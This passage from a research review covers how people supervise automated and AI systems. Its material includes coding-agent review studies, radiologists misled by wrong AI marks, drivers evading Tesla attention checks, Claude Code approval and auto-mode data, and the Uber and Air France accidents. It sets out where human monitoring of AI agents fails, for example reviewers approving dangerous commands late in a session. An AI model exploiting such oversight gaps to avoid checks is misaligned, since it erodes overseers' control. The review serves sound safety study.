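Supervisors who know when they are unsure can ask for help or take longer, but the programmers in the coding-agent experiment mostly did not know. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they handed over the work with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their first-round results did not measurably improve the match between confidence and success. The less experienced programmers missed more defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues report that their confidence was not lower to match.

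People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and not the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. Some people simply give higher ratings than others, so a manager could not use the ratings to identify the most thorough reviewer.

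In the assertion experiment, confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether participants were right or wrong. Most of the assertions each participant judged had a plain-English explanatory comment. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than no comment (4.25 against 3.99), and less accurate than comments that matched the assertion exactly.

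In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help people check a computer-use agent, a program that operates a web browser for its user. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an existing agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

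The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The study used different tasks for each summary, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

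In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display that linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the ordinary display (35 of 48 judgements correct) and 77.1 percent with the new one (37 of 48). The published figures imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers, or 46 percent, with either display, and that the gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

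When people caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. With the new display, they were less confident when they caught an error, averaging 4.2. The display may have contributed directly to this misplaced confidence, because it marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted according to the agent's own record. A requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met therefore got a green tick.

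With 12 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the effect on accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, and the interval for speed also includes no effect. All participants already had some experience with agents, and the study did not compare them by level of expertise. The study is best read as a warning that faster, more confident checking can leave the miss rate unchanged.

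### Radiologists given wrong advice

Radiology offers better comparisons between levels of expertise because training and years in practice are easy to establish. In the influential *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the average percentage of mammograms each group rated correctly, with the standard deviation between radiologists in brackets.

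| Experience | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 (11.7) | 19.8 (14.0) |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 (10.1) | 24.8 (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 82.3 (4.2) | 45.5 (9.1) |

When the machine's advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate, so a test using only those cases would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still rated over half of the mammograms incorrectly.

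With correct advice, very experienced radiologists differed much less from one another than inexperienced ones did. Each radiologist rated only 28 such mammograms in the main set, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 7 or 8 points among equally able people. The inexperienced group's standard deviation was larger than that, so its members probably did differ in ability. With wrong advice, the spread also shrank with experience, but each radiologist rated only 12 such mammograms, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 11 to 14 points. The smaller spread is therefore weak evidence that experienced radiologists resist bad advice more consistently.

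Wrong advice was also more common in the experiment than it would be for a supervisor in real work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated and that the results cannot be applied directly to practice. Later experiments used commercial software and compared each radiologist's readings with and without it.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On half of the scans, the software marked an aneurysm in a place where there was none. Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists rated these places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in seven, and they recommended more than twice as many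 follow-up MRI scans. The three most experienced radiologists rated the places as certainly normal in 19 readings both with and without the software.

The software both helped and harmed the least experienced readers most. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the most experienced readers found 94 percent without it and 97 percent with it. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in this experiment, unlike in those with programmers. Readers who gave more uncertain ratings tended to be less accurate, perhaps because inexperienced readers were both less certain and less accurate.

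A newer experiment suggests that experience protects less well when the software misses something. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on a study published in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

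Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers only slightly less when the AI was on, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4 percent shorter. These small changes seem unlikely to account for the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the system had not marked it.

They also dismissed more of the system's false alarms, correctly judging 39 percent of the normal cases it had marked to be normal, up from 21 percent. Fewer reports of cancer in both kinds of case would fit a higher threshold for reporting cancer, but everyone read without AI first, so other explanations are possible. In a separate Milan study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

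These experiments suggest that experienced radiologists are misled less by a false mark than by a missing one. A false mark directs them to a spot they can judge for themselves, but when a mark is missing, they have to keep searching as if the software were not there. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different scans, software and measures, and one had only three readers at each level of experience.

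Years of experience are a poor way to decide who should work with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many of the groups it compared contained only one reader. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger sample, 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI helped some and harmed others, and years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and experience with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

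Yu and colleagues measured how much each person's performance changed with AI, so their result is compatible with the finding that experts catch more wrong advice. An expert can change little and still make fewer errors than a novice who improves a lot. But a hospital that wants to know whether AI makes a particular radiologist better or worse would have to test that radiologist with and without it.

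### Supervising several robots

Some differences between supervisors come from general abilities rather than job training. Researchers have studied these in simulations where one person supervises several robots and must choose which to attend to. In *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012), Chen and Barnes asked people to manage a team of simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that proposed new routes. In one of their two experiments, RoboLeader was 60 or 90 percent reliable, and its errors were either mostly missed problems or mostly false alarms.

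People with stronger spatial ability did better on tasks that required visual scanning, such as finding targets. Attention control (the ability to focus and switch focus) and video game experience were related to how well people handled all their tasks together. This doesn't show that gaming trains good supervisors, because people who already divide their attention well may enjoy games more.

An earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence (2009) suggests that the same fault in a machine can affect two people differently. Participants acted as a vehicle's gunner, with help from an unreliable alerting system, while also controlling a robot. Those who rated their attention control as high did worse when the system was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, while those who rated it as low did worse when it was prone to misses. A likely reason is that people who find it hard to divide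 their attention depend on the alerts, while those who find it easier stop heeding alerts that are often false.

Tuning the alerts for the average person could therefore make them worse for both groups. However, these were simulated military tasks, and the participants had much less practice than professional operators, so the results don't establish how many robots a trained supervisor can safely manage.

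### Why experts can be complacent

Expertise mainly helps people recognise a failure once they are examining it, but complacency makes them examine the machine's work less often. Merritt and colleagues cite research that found complacency in both experts and novices.

An expert who checks less of a machine's work than a novice can miss more of its failures, despite being better at recognising them. Suppose the expert examines half of the work and recognises 90 percent of the failures in it, while the novice examines four-fifths and recognises 60 percent. The expert misses 55 percent of all failures and the novice misses 52 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a test in which people must judge every item can overstate how well an expert will supervise on an ordinary day.

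Experts often have good reasons to examine less. They may have often seen the system perform well, and their other work may be more valuable than repeated checking. In the aneurysm experiment, the most experienced radiologists took 118 seconds per scan with the software and 154 without it, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But Kim and colleagues had chosen the scans for the software's correct detections and false alarms, not for aneurysms it had missed, so the experiment could not show whether faster reading would lead radiologists to overlook those aneurysms too. Many of the readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to find nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss.

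Experts can also feel pressure not to disagree with a machine. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark from the software for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a mark, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to explain why. An expert under this pressure may recognize an error and still not overrule it. Experts may also lose some skill after long use of AI, and experiments lasting an hour or two cannot detect that loss.

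## Deployed systems: field observation and accident investigations

Researchers have studied how people supervise machines over weeks and months by putting cameras in cars, observing work in railway signalling centres, comparing hospital records and analysing software logs. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many failures there were to catch, so most field studies measure behaviour, such as where people look or how often they intervene, rather than the proportion of failures they miss.

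### A month with a partly automated car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on several month-long studies of people driving level 2 cars. In an early one, some volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while others had only adaptive cruise control, which doesn't steer. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on as when driving manually.

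In a later Volvo study, 29 volunteers were distracted for 30 percent of the time they used the system (Carsifu, *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*). Some multitasked more as they got used to the car, while others did so from the beginning (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*). Comparisons with manual driving probably overstate the effect of the automation, because people tend to switch it on when the road is easy and a glance at the phone seems safe. Changes over the month are better evidence, although traffic and routes can change too.

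The most detailed study concerns a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Its Autopilot system requires the driver's hands on the wheel, and the car checks for them by sensing small turning forces. If it senses none for a while, it displays a message and a flashing light. If the driver does not respond, it adds sounds, then slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. The participants drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98 percent of which ended at the first, silent stage.

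| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's alerts before they became unpleasant. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel in the periods around silent alerts rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time spent looking off the road and on activities such as using a phone each rose by 9 points. In week 4, drivers put their hands back on the wheel no faster than in week 1 (about 2.8 seconds after the alert began), but they took them off again about a second sooner after it ended.

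Learning therefore made the system easier for drivers to use, but they supervised it less well. An engineer who looked only at escalated alerts would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

The alerts are an imperfect measure of attention. In about half of the silent alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only within ten seconds of an alert, and could not see where the driver was looking in about a third of cases. They had no comparison group without reminders, and did not measure whether drivers missed more hazards.

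Drivers varied widely. They received an average of 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A fleet manager could probably prevent much of the most extreme behaviour by dealing with a few drivers, but the drift towards brief, frequent lapses was more widespread.

### What driver monitoring changes

Tesla's attention reminders got drivers to keep their hands on the wheel more of the time, but briefly drew their eyes off the road. Drivers had no hands on the wheel for 48 percent of the ten seconds before a silent alert and 35 percent of the ten seconds after it. During the alert, the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent, because many looked at the central screen where the message appeared.

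IIHS president David Harkey argued that drivers learn to do whatever the system rewards, so they will nudge the wheel if the car accepts that as proof of attention. In the Tesla study, drivers sometimes did this with a knee.

Lockouts may discourage serious misuse. They became rarer over the month, but one driver accounted for most of them, so the evidence is close to a case study. Three of the four drivers who were locked out later tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, so they may not have noticed or understood the lockout message.

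A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head should detect inattention better than a steering sensor, though even a good camera cannot show whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. The Teslas had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time.

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems. It rated one adequate, two marginal and 11 poor (Fortune, 2024). IIHS (2024) said that many systems did not properly check whether the driver was looking at the road, and that many reminders came too late or were too weak. The ratings compare designs with the institute's own criteria, so they are not evidence that drivers of higher-rated cars catch more failures.

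### Railway signallers

Experienced professionals using the same automated system also supervise it very differently. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers can switch it off, block it on one section of track, or set a route before it does. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict that from experience.

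Every five seconds, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing, in 24 sessions at eight workstations, all from 4:30 to 6 p.m. On average, signallers spent 48 percent of the time purely monitoring, but this ranged from 16 to 73 percent. Interventions took between 1 and 19 percent of the time. "Quiet time", when they were doing something unrelated to signalling, took between 4 and 66 percent.

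Traffic at each workstation was nearly the same from one session to the next, so Balfe and colleagues attribute most of these differences to the individual signallers. They observed three of the signallers twice. One behaved almost identically both times, another behaved differently when there was disruption, and the third intervened at very different rates on two days that both ran smoothly. Some of the apparent between-person variation in this study may therefore be within-person variation.

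The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly, although laboratory studies usually find that competence and reliability matter most for trust. Signallers agreed that the system worked well in normal conditions, and most thought it coped badly with disruption, so both groups may have known equally well how competent it was.

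The sample was small for so many comparisons. With 19 statements and three types of behaviour, chance alone would produce about three significant results, and the researchers found nine. Differences in understanding could plausibly explain the differences in intervention, but signallers who rarely intervene may also have more opportunity to learn what the system does when left alone.

Nobody measured whether the interventions were necessary or whether the signallers missed any errors. Fewer interventions could mean better judgement or less checking. Signallers who found the system easy to understand also had more quiet time, which could be a sensible use of attention or early complacency. No signaller left a workstation for as long as three minutes.

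### Doctors working without the AI

People in the car and railway studies mostly worked with the automation switched on, but Bainbridge's prediction that monitoring erodes skill concerns how they perform when the automation is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that began routinely using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

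The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations beforehand (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent), according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. AI exposure was still associated with a lower detection rate after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

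Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the rate fell at several centres and for most of the doctors. The study is too small to show which doctors were affected, because each of the 19 performed, on average, only about 42 of the examinations before and 34 after. Even if every doctor's true rate had fallen by exactly six points, about five would appear to have improved by chance.

The main objection is that the before-and-after comparison has no control group. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, not the share of adenomas found, so it also falls if fewer patients have one. After the centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. This stopped doctors from choosing which patients to examine unaided, but it did not make the later patients comparable with the earlier ones. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary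 University of London suggested that doctors may also have been more tired, because the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382.

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp and searched less thoroughly, rather than lost skill. A few months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help distinguish the two explanations, because a habit of attention should recover faster than a lost skill. The study is evidence that unaided detection fell soon after AI arrived, but a controlled study is needed to establish why. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, made the stronger claim that it was the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

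### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can observe supervision on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

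Anthropic's interpretation that users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Some new users may have kept the default of approving each action. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who dislike the tool may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced users a different group from the new ones. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught an error, since in 17 percent of cases people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

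Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, shows the opposite: the agent asked in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Users also corrected the agent after about 46 percent of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, yet that code contained 0.47 newly introduced security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, against 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. The comparison is rough, because an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses and the projects may have differed, but it suggests that people can correct an agent often and still miss security weaknesses.

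An analyst cannot tell from logs whether an approval was justified. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the first figure as a sign of reflexive clicking, but a careful reviewer could also have a high approval rate. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who stopped only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. The log records the click but not whether the person read the command. Often it doesn't show whether the command was harmful either, since deleting a folder can be routine or disastrous depending on whether another copy exists. To judge an interruption, an analyst would also need to know what the agent would have done next.

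In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second program rather than the user checks each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

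The decline resembles a vigilance decrement, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can tell whether they became less willing to refuse commands or less able to distinguish unsafe ones from safe ones. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so developers protecting their own files may well do better. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

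Adding the human check to the automatic one would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's.

People who review code carefully do not necessarily review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not (70 versus 43 percent), even after adjusting for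 how long and how often the developers had used agents. The data are self-reported and come from a single point in time, so they cannot show that knowing about risks makes anyone careless.

Developers differed in how much autonomy they gave the agent, and these differences mattered more than the type of work. Stable differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2 percent. The remaining 70 percent includes measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusted the agent with most. A company that sets one approval rule for each type of task would therefore fail to address much of the variation.

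Subject knowledge seems to help people get results from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users who appeared to be at intermediate level or above. When something went wrong, the rates were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well could make the user look more expert. Passing tests could also count as verification, but tests missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

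### Tempe, 2018

Usage logs cover a great deal of supervision but few serious failures, while accident investigators can spend months examining one. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

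The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

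No participant in the simulator studies could have taken over in 0.2 seconds, but the operator's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The operator had been looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

The NTSB assessed the Uber operator's condition separately from the company's practices. It found that a personal phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip, and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A lack of training is a weaker explanation, because Uber trained its operators and banned them from using phones while driving.

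Uber's organisational failures were extensive. A few months before the accident, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with that braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

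The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The operator missed this particular failure because of distraction, but Uber's decisions had made one person's distraction enough to cause a death. Those decisions would have put even a more conscientious operator at risk of the same mistake on a bad night. After the accident, Uber put a second person back in the cars, monitored operators in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking on.

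### Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The crew were awake and trying to solve the problem, so driver monitoring would not have helped them. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The autopilot was flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. One of the two co-pilots took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously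 for 54 seconds, but nobody on the flight deck identified the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling, and it hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute. After that, the pilots mainly had difficulty understanding what the aircraft was doing. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated it as invalid and silenced the stall warning. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the warning could start again, making it seem that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

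The BEA attributed part of the crew's response to operator state. The sudden disconnection startled the pilots, and their cooperation broke down as they failed to make sense of it. The BEA did not list fatigue among the causes. In training, neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and pilots generally had little exposure to stall warnings.

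Other causes were organisational. The cockpit displays did not clearly show that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. Air France had started replacing the probes, which were known to be vulnerable to ice, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit without clearly dividing roles between the co-pilots.

The BEA's report found that the co-pilots had never trained for the situation they faced. They could not have forgotten a skill they never learned, so the accident does not prove that automation makes pilots forget how to fly, though people often cite it as proof. Regular manual flying at lower altitudes might not have prepared them either, because an aircraft handles differently in thin air. The accident better fits another part of Bainbridge's argument, that operators have to take over from automation when the task has become unusually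 difficult.

### The failures that supervisors caught

Accident reports describe failures that supervisors did not catch. When an operator brakes in time or a crew keeps an aircraft level, there is usually no investigation, so accident reports alone cannot show how often supervisors miss failures.

Accident investigations can also make a risk factor look more common than it is. Suppose supervisors look away 30 percent of the time, and miss 80 percent of failures when looking away but only 5 percent when watching. Of 1,000 failures spread evenly over time, they would miss 240 while looking away and 35 while watching. The 725 failures they caught would leave no report. An investigator would see only the 275 accidents, 87 percent of them involving a supervisor who was looking away, and could easily conclude that supervisors hardly ever watch.

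The BEA partly avoided this problem by examining 13 earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Apart from some deliberate descents, those crews generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, even though several had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. Poor recognition was therefore not enough to cause a crash. Air France 447 differed in the crew's sustained nose-up input and failure to recover from the stall that followed. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate how often crews would make those mistakes, particularly since less serious events often go unreported.

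Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warning seem more obvious than it was. A reader of the BEA report knows that the stall warning was genuine, but the pilots heard it among other alerts, after instruments had given them false readings. The NTSB's judgement that an attentive operator could have avoided the Tempe collision or made it less severe involves less hindsight, because watching the road was the operator's job whether or not anyone was crossing. Even so, it doesn't establish how many people would still have been paying attention at that moment after months of routine test drives.

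## Trials of automation that adapts to the operator's state

After the Tempe crash, Uber monitored its test operators in real time, so that someone could react when an operator stopped watching the road. Adaptive automation does part of this monitoring and response itself, by adjusting how much of the work it handles.

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) contrasts automation that adapts to the operator's state with static and adaptable automation. Static automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, does a fixed share of the work whenever it is on. Adaptable automation lets the operator change that share, but making the change is an extra task for someone who may already be too busy.

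### The control loop

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, built a system for air traffic controllers that repeats five steps:

1. It measures the electrical activity of the controller's brain through electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG).
2. It estimates the controller's vigilance from this recording, as a score that should lie between 0 and 1.
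3. Every five minutes, it decides whether vigilance has been mainly high or mainly low, using a threshold set for that controller.
4. If vigilance has been low, it changes the automation by handing some tasks back to the controller.
5. It observes the effect by continuing to measure, and takes the tasks over again once vigilance has recovered.

This system gives a bored person more to do, while other adaptive systems take work away from an overloaded person. A system that confuses the two states will make either one worse. This is a serious problem because Aich and colleagues found that existing monitors cannot reliably tell underload from overload in air traffic control. Sleepiness is even harder to handle, because taking work away from a sleepy supervisor may leave them with even less to keep them awake, but giving them work puts a sleepy person in control.

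### What can trigger a change

Designers have used four main kinds of trigger, alone or in combination.

| Trigger | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Switch on an aircraft's defences when a weapon-delivery sequence begins | Misses events the designer did not foresee, and ignores whether the person needs help |
| Performance | Add help when the person has missed several signals | Reacts only after mistakes, and often has few of them to judge from |
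| Physiology | Hand work back when EEG suggests low vigilance | Mistakes other changes in the body for the one it is looking for |
| Model of the operator | Add help when the calculated task load is high | Treats everyone as the typical operator in the model |

Performance is the most direct evidence that an operator needs help, but an operator supervising a reliable machine may do nothing measurable for hours. The main advantage of physiological signals is that they are available continuously. A model of task load needs no sensors on the operator, but its estimate is the same whether the operator is rested or exhausted.

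### Supervising several uninhabited vehicles

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports a trial of automation triggered by the operator's performance. Sixteen young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with a drone and a ground robot. They identified targets in the drone's images, steered the robot round obstacles and answered radio calls. They also watched a map and pressed a key when they noticed that an icon had moved, which sometimes happened without warning.

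Each participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the static condition, software began identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the same software started at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The table shows results from the second half of each mission.

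| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed (percent) | 22.6 | 42.9 | 57.8 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly (percent) | 29.7 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Workload rating for the whole mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between adaptive and static automation were significant for noticing map changes and for workload, but not for the questions. The paper gives the improvement in noticing map changes as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another, but its averages imply 35 percent.

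Withholding help from people who did not need it cannot explain most of the 15-point advantage of the adaptive missions over the static ones. The software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those 60 the participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static missions. Even if they had noticed every map change in the other four, the adaptive average would have been less than 4 points above the static one. Under the heavier of two workloads, the software came on every time, so the two arrangements were identical in practice, yet the effect of automation did not differ significantly between the workloads. The 15-point difference may have been partly chance, or participants may have behaved differently for some reason the experiment did not measure.

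Four events are also too few to show which operators need help. An operator who notices 60 percent of map changes in the long run would notice fewer than half of a set of four about 18 percent of the time, and would then get unneeded help. An operator who notices only 30 percent would notice at least two of the four about 35 percent of the time, and would then get no help.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive automation evens out differences between people. In one set of missions, three participants did well enough early on to get no help, and the other 13 caught up with them by the end. The gap would probably have narrowed somewhat anyway, because people selected for a high score on four events tend to score closer to the average on the next four.

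The experiment is good evidence that automating one task frees attention for another, but weak evidence for adapting automation to the individual. It did not measure how often participants caught the target software's mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, measured the detection of automation failures directly. It used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, and participants again caught few of the automated routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group then did the routine's job by hand for ten minutes, while in a second group only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. Both groups caught significantly more failures once the automation was back on. The first group's fixed schedule worked without measuring anyone's state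 and resembles the short period of manual control that Bainbridge suggested for each shift.

### Air traffic controllers and EEG

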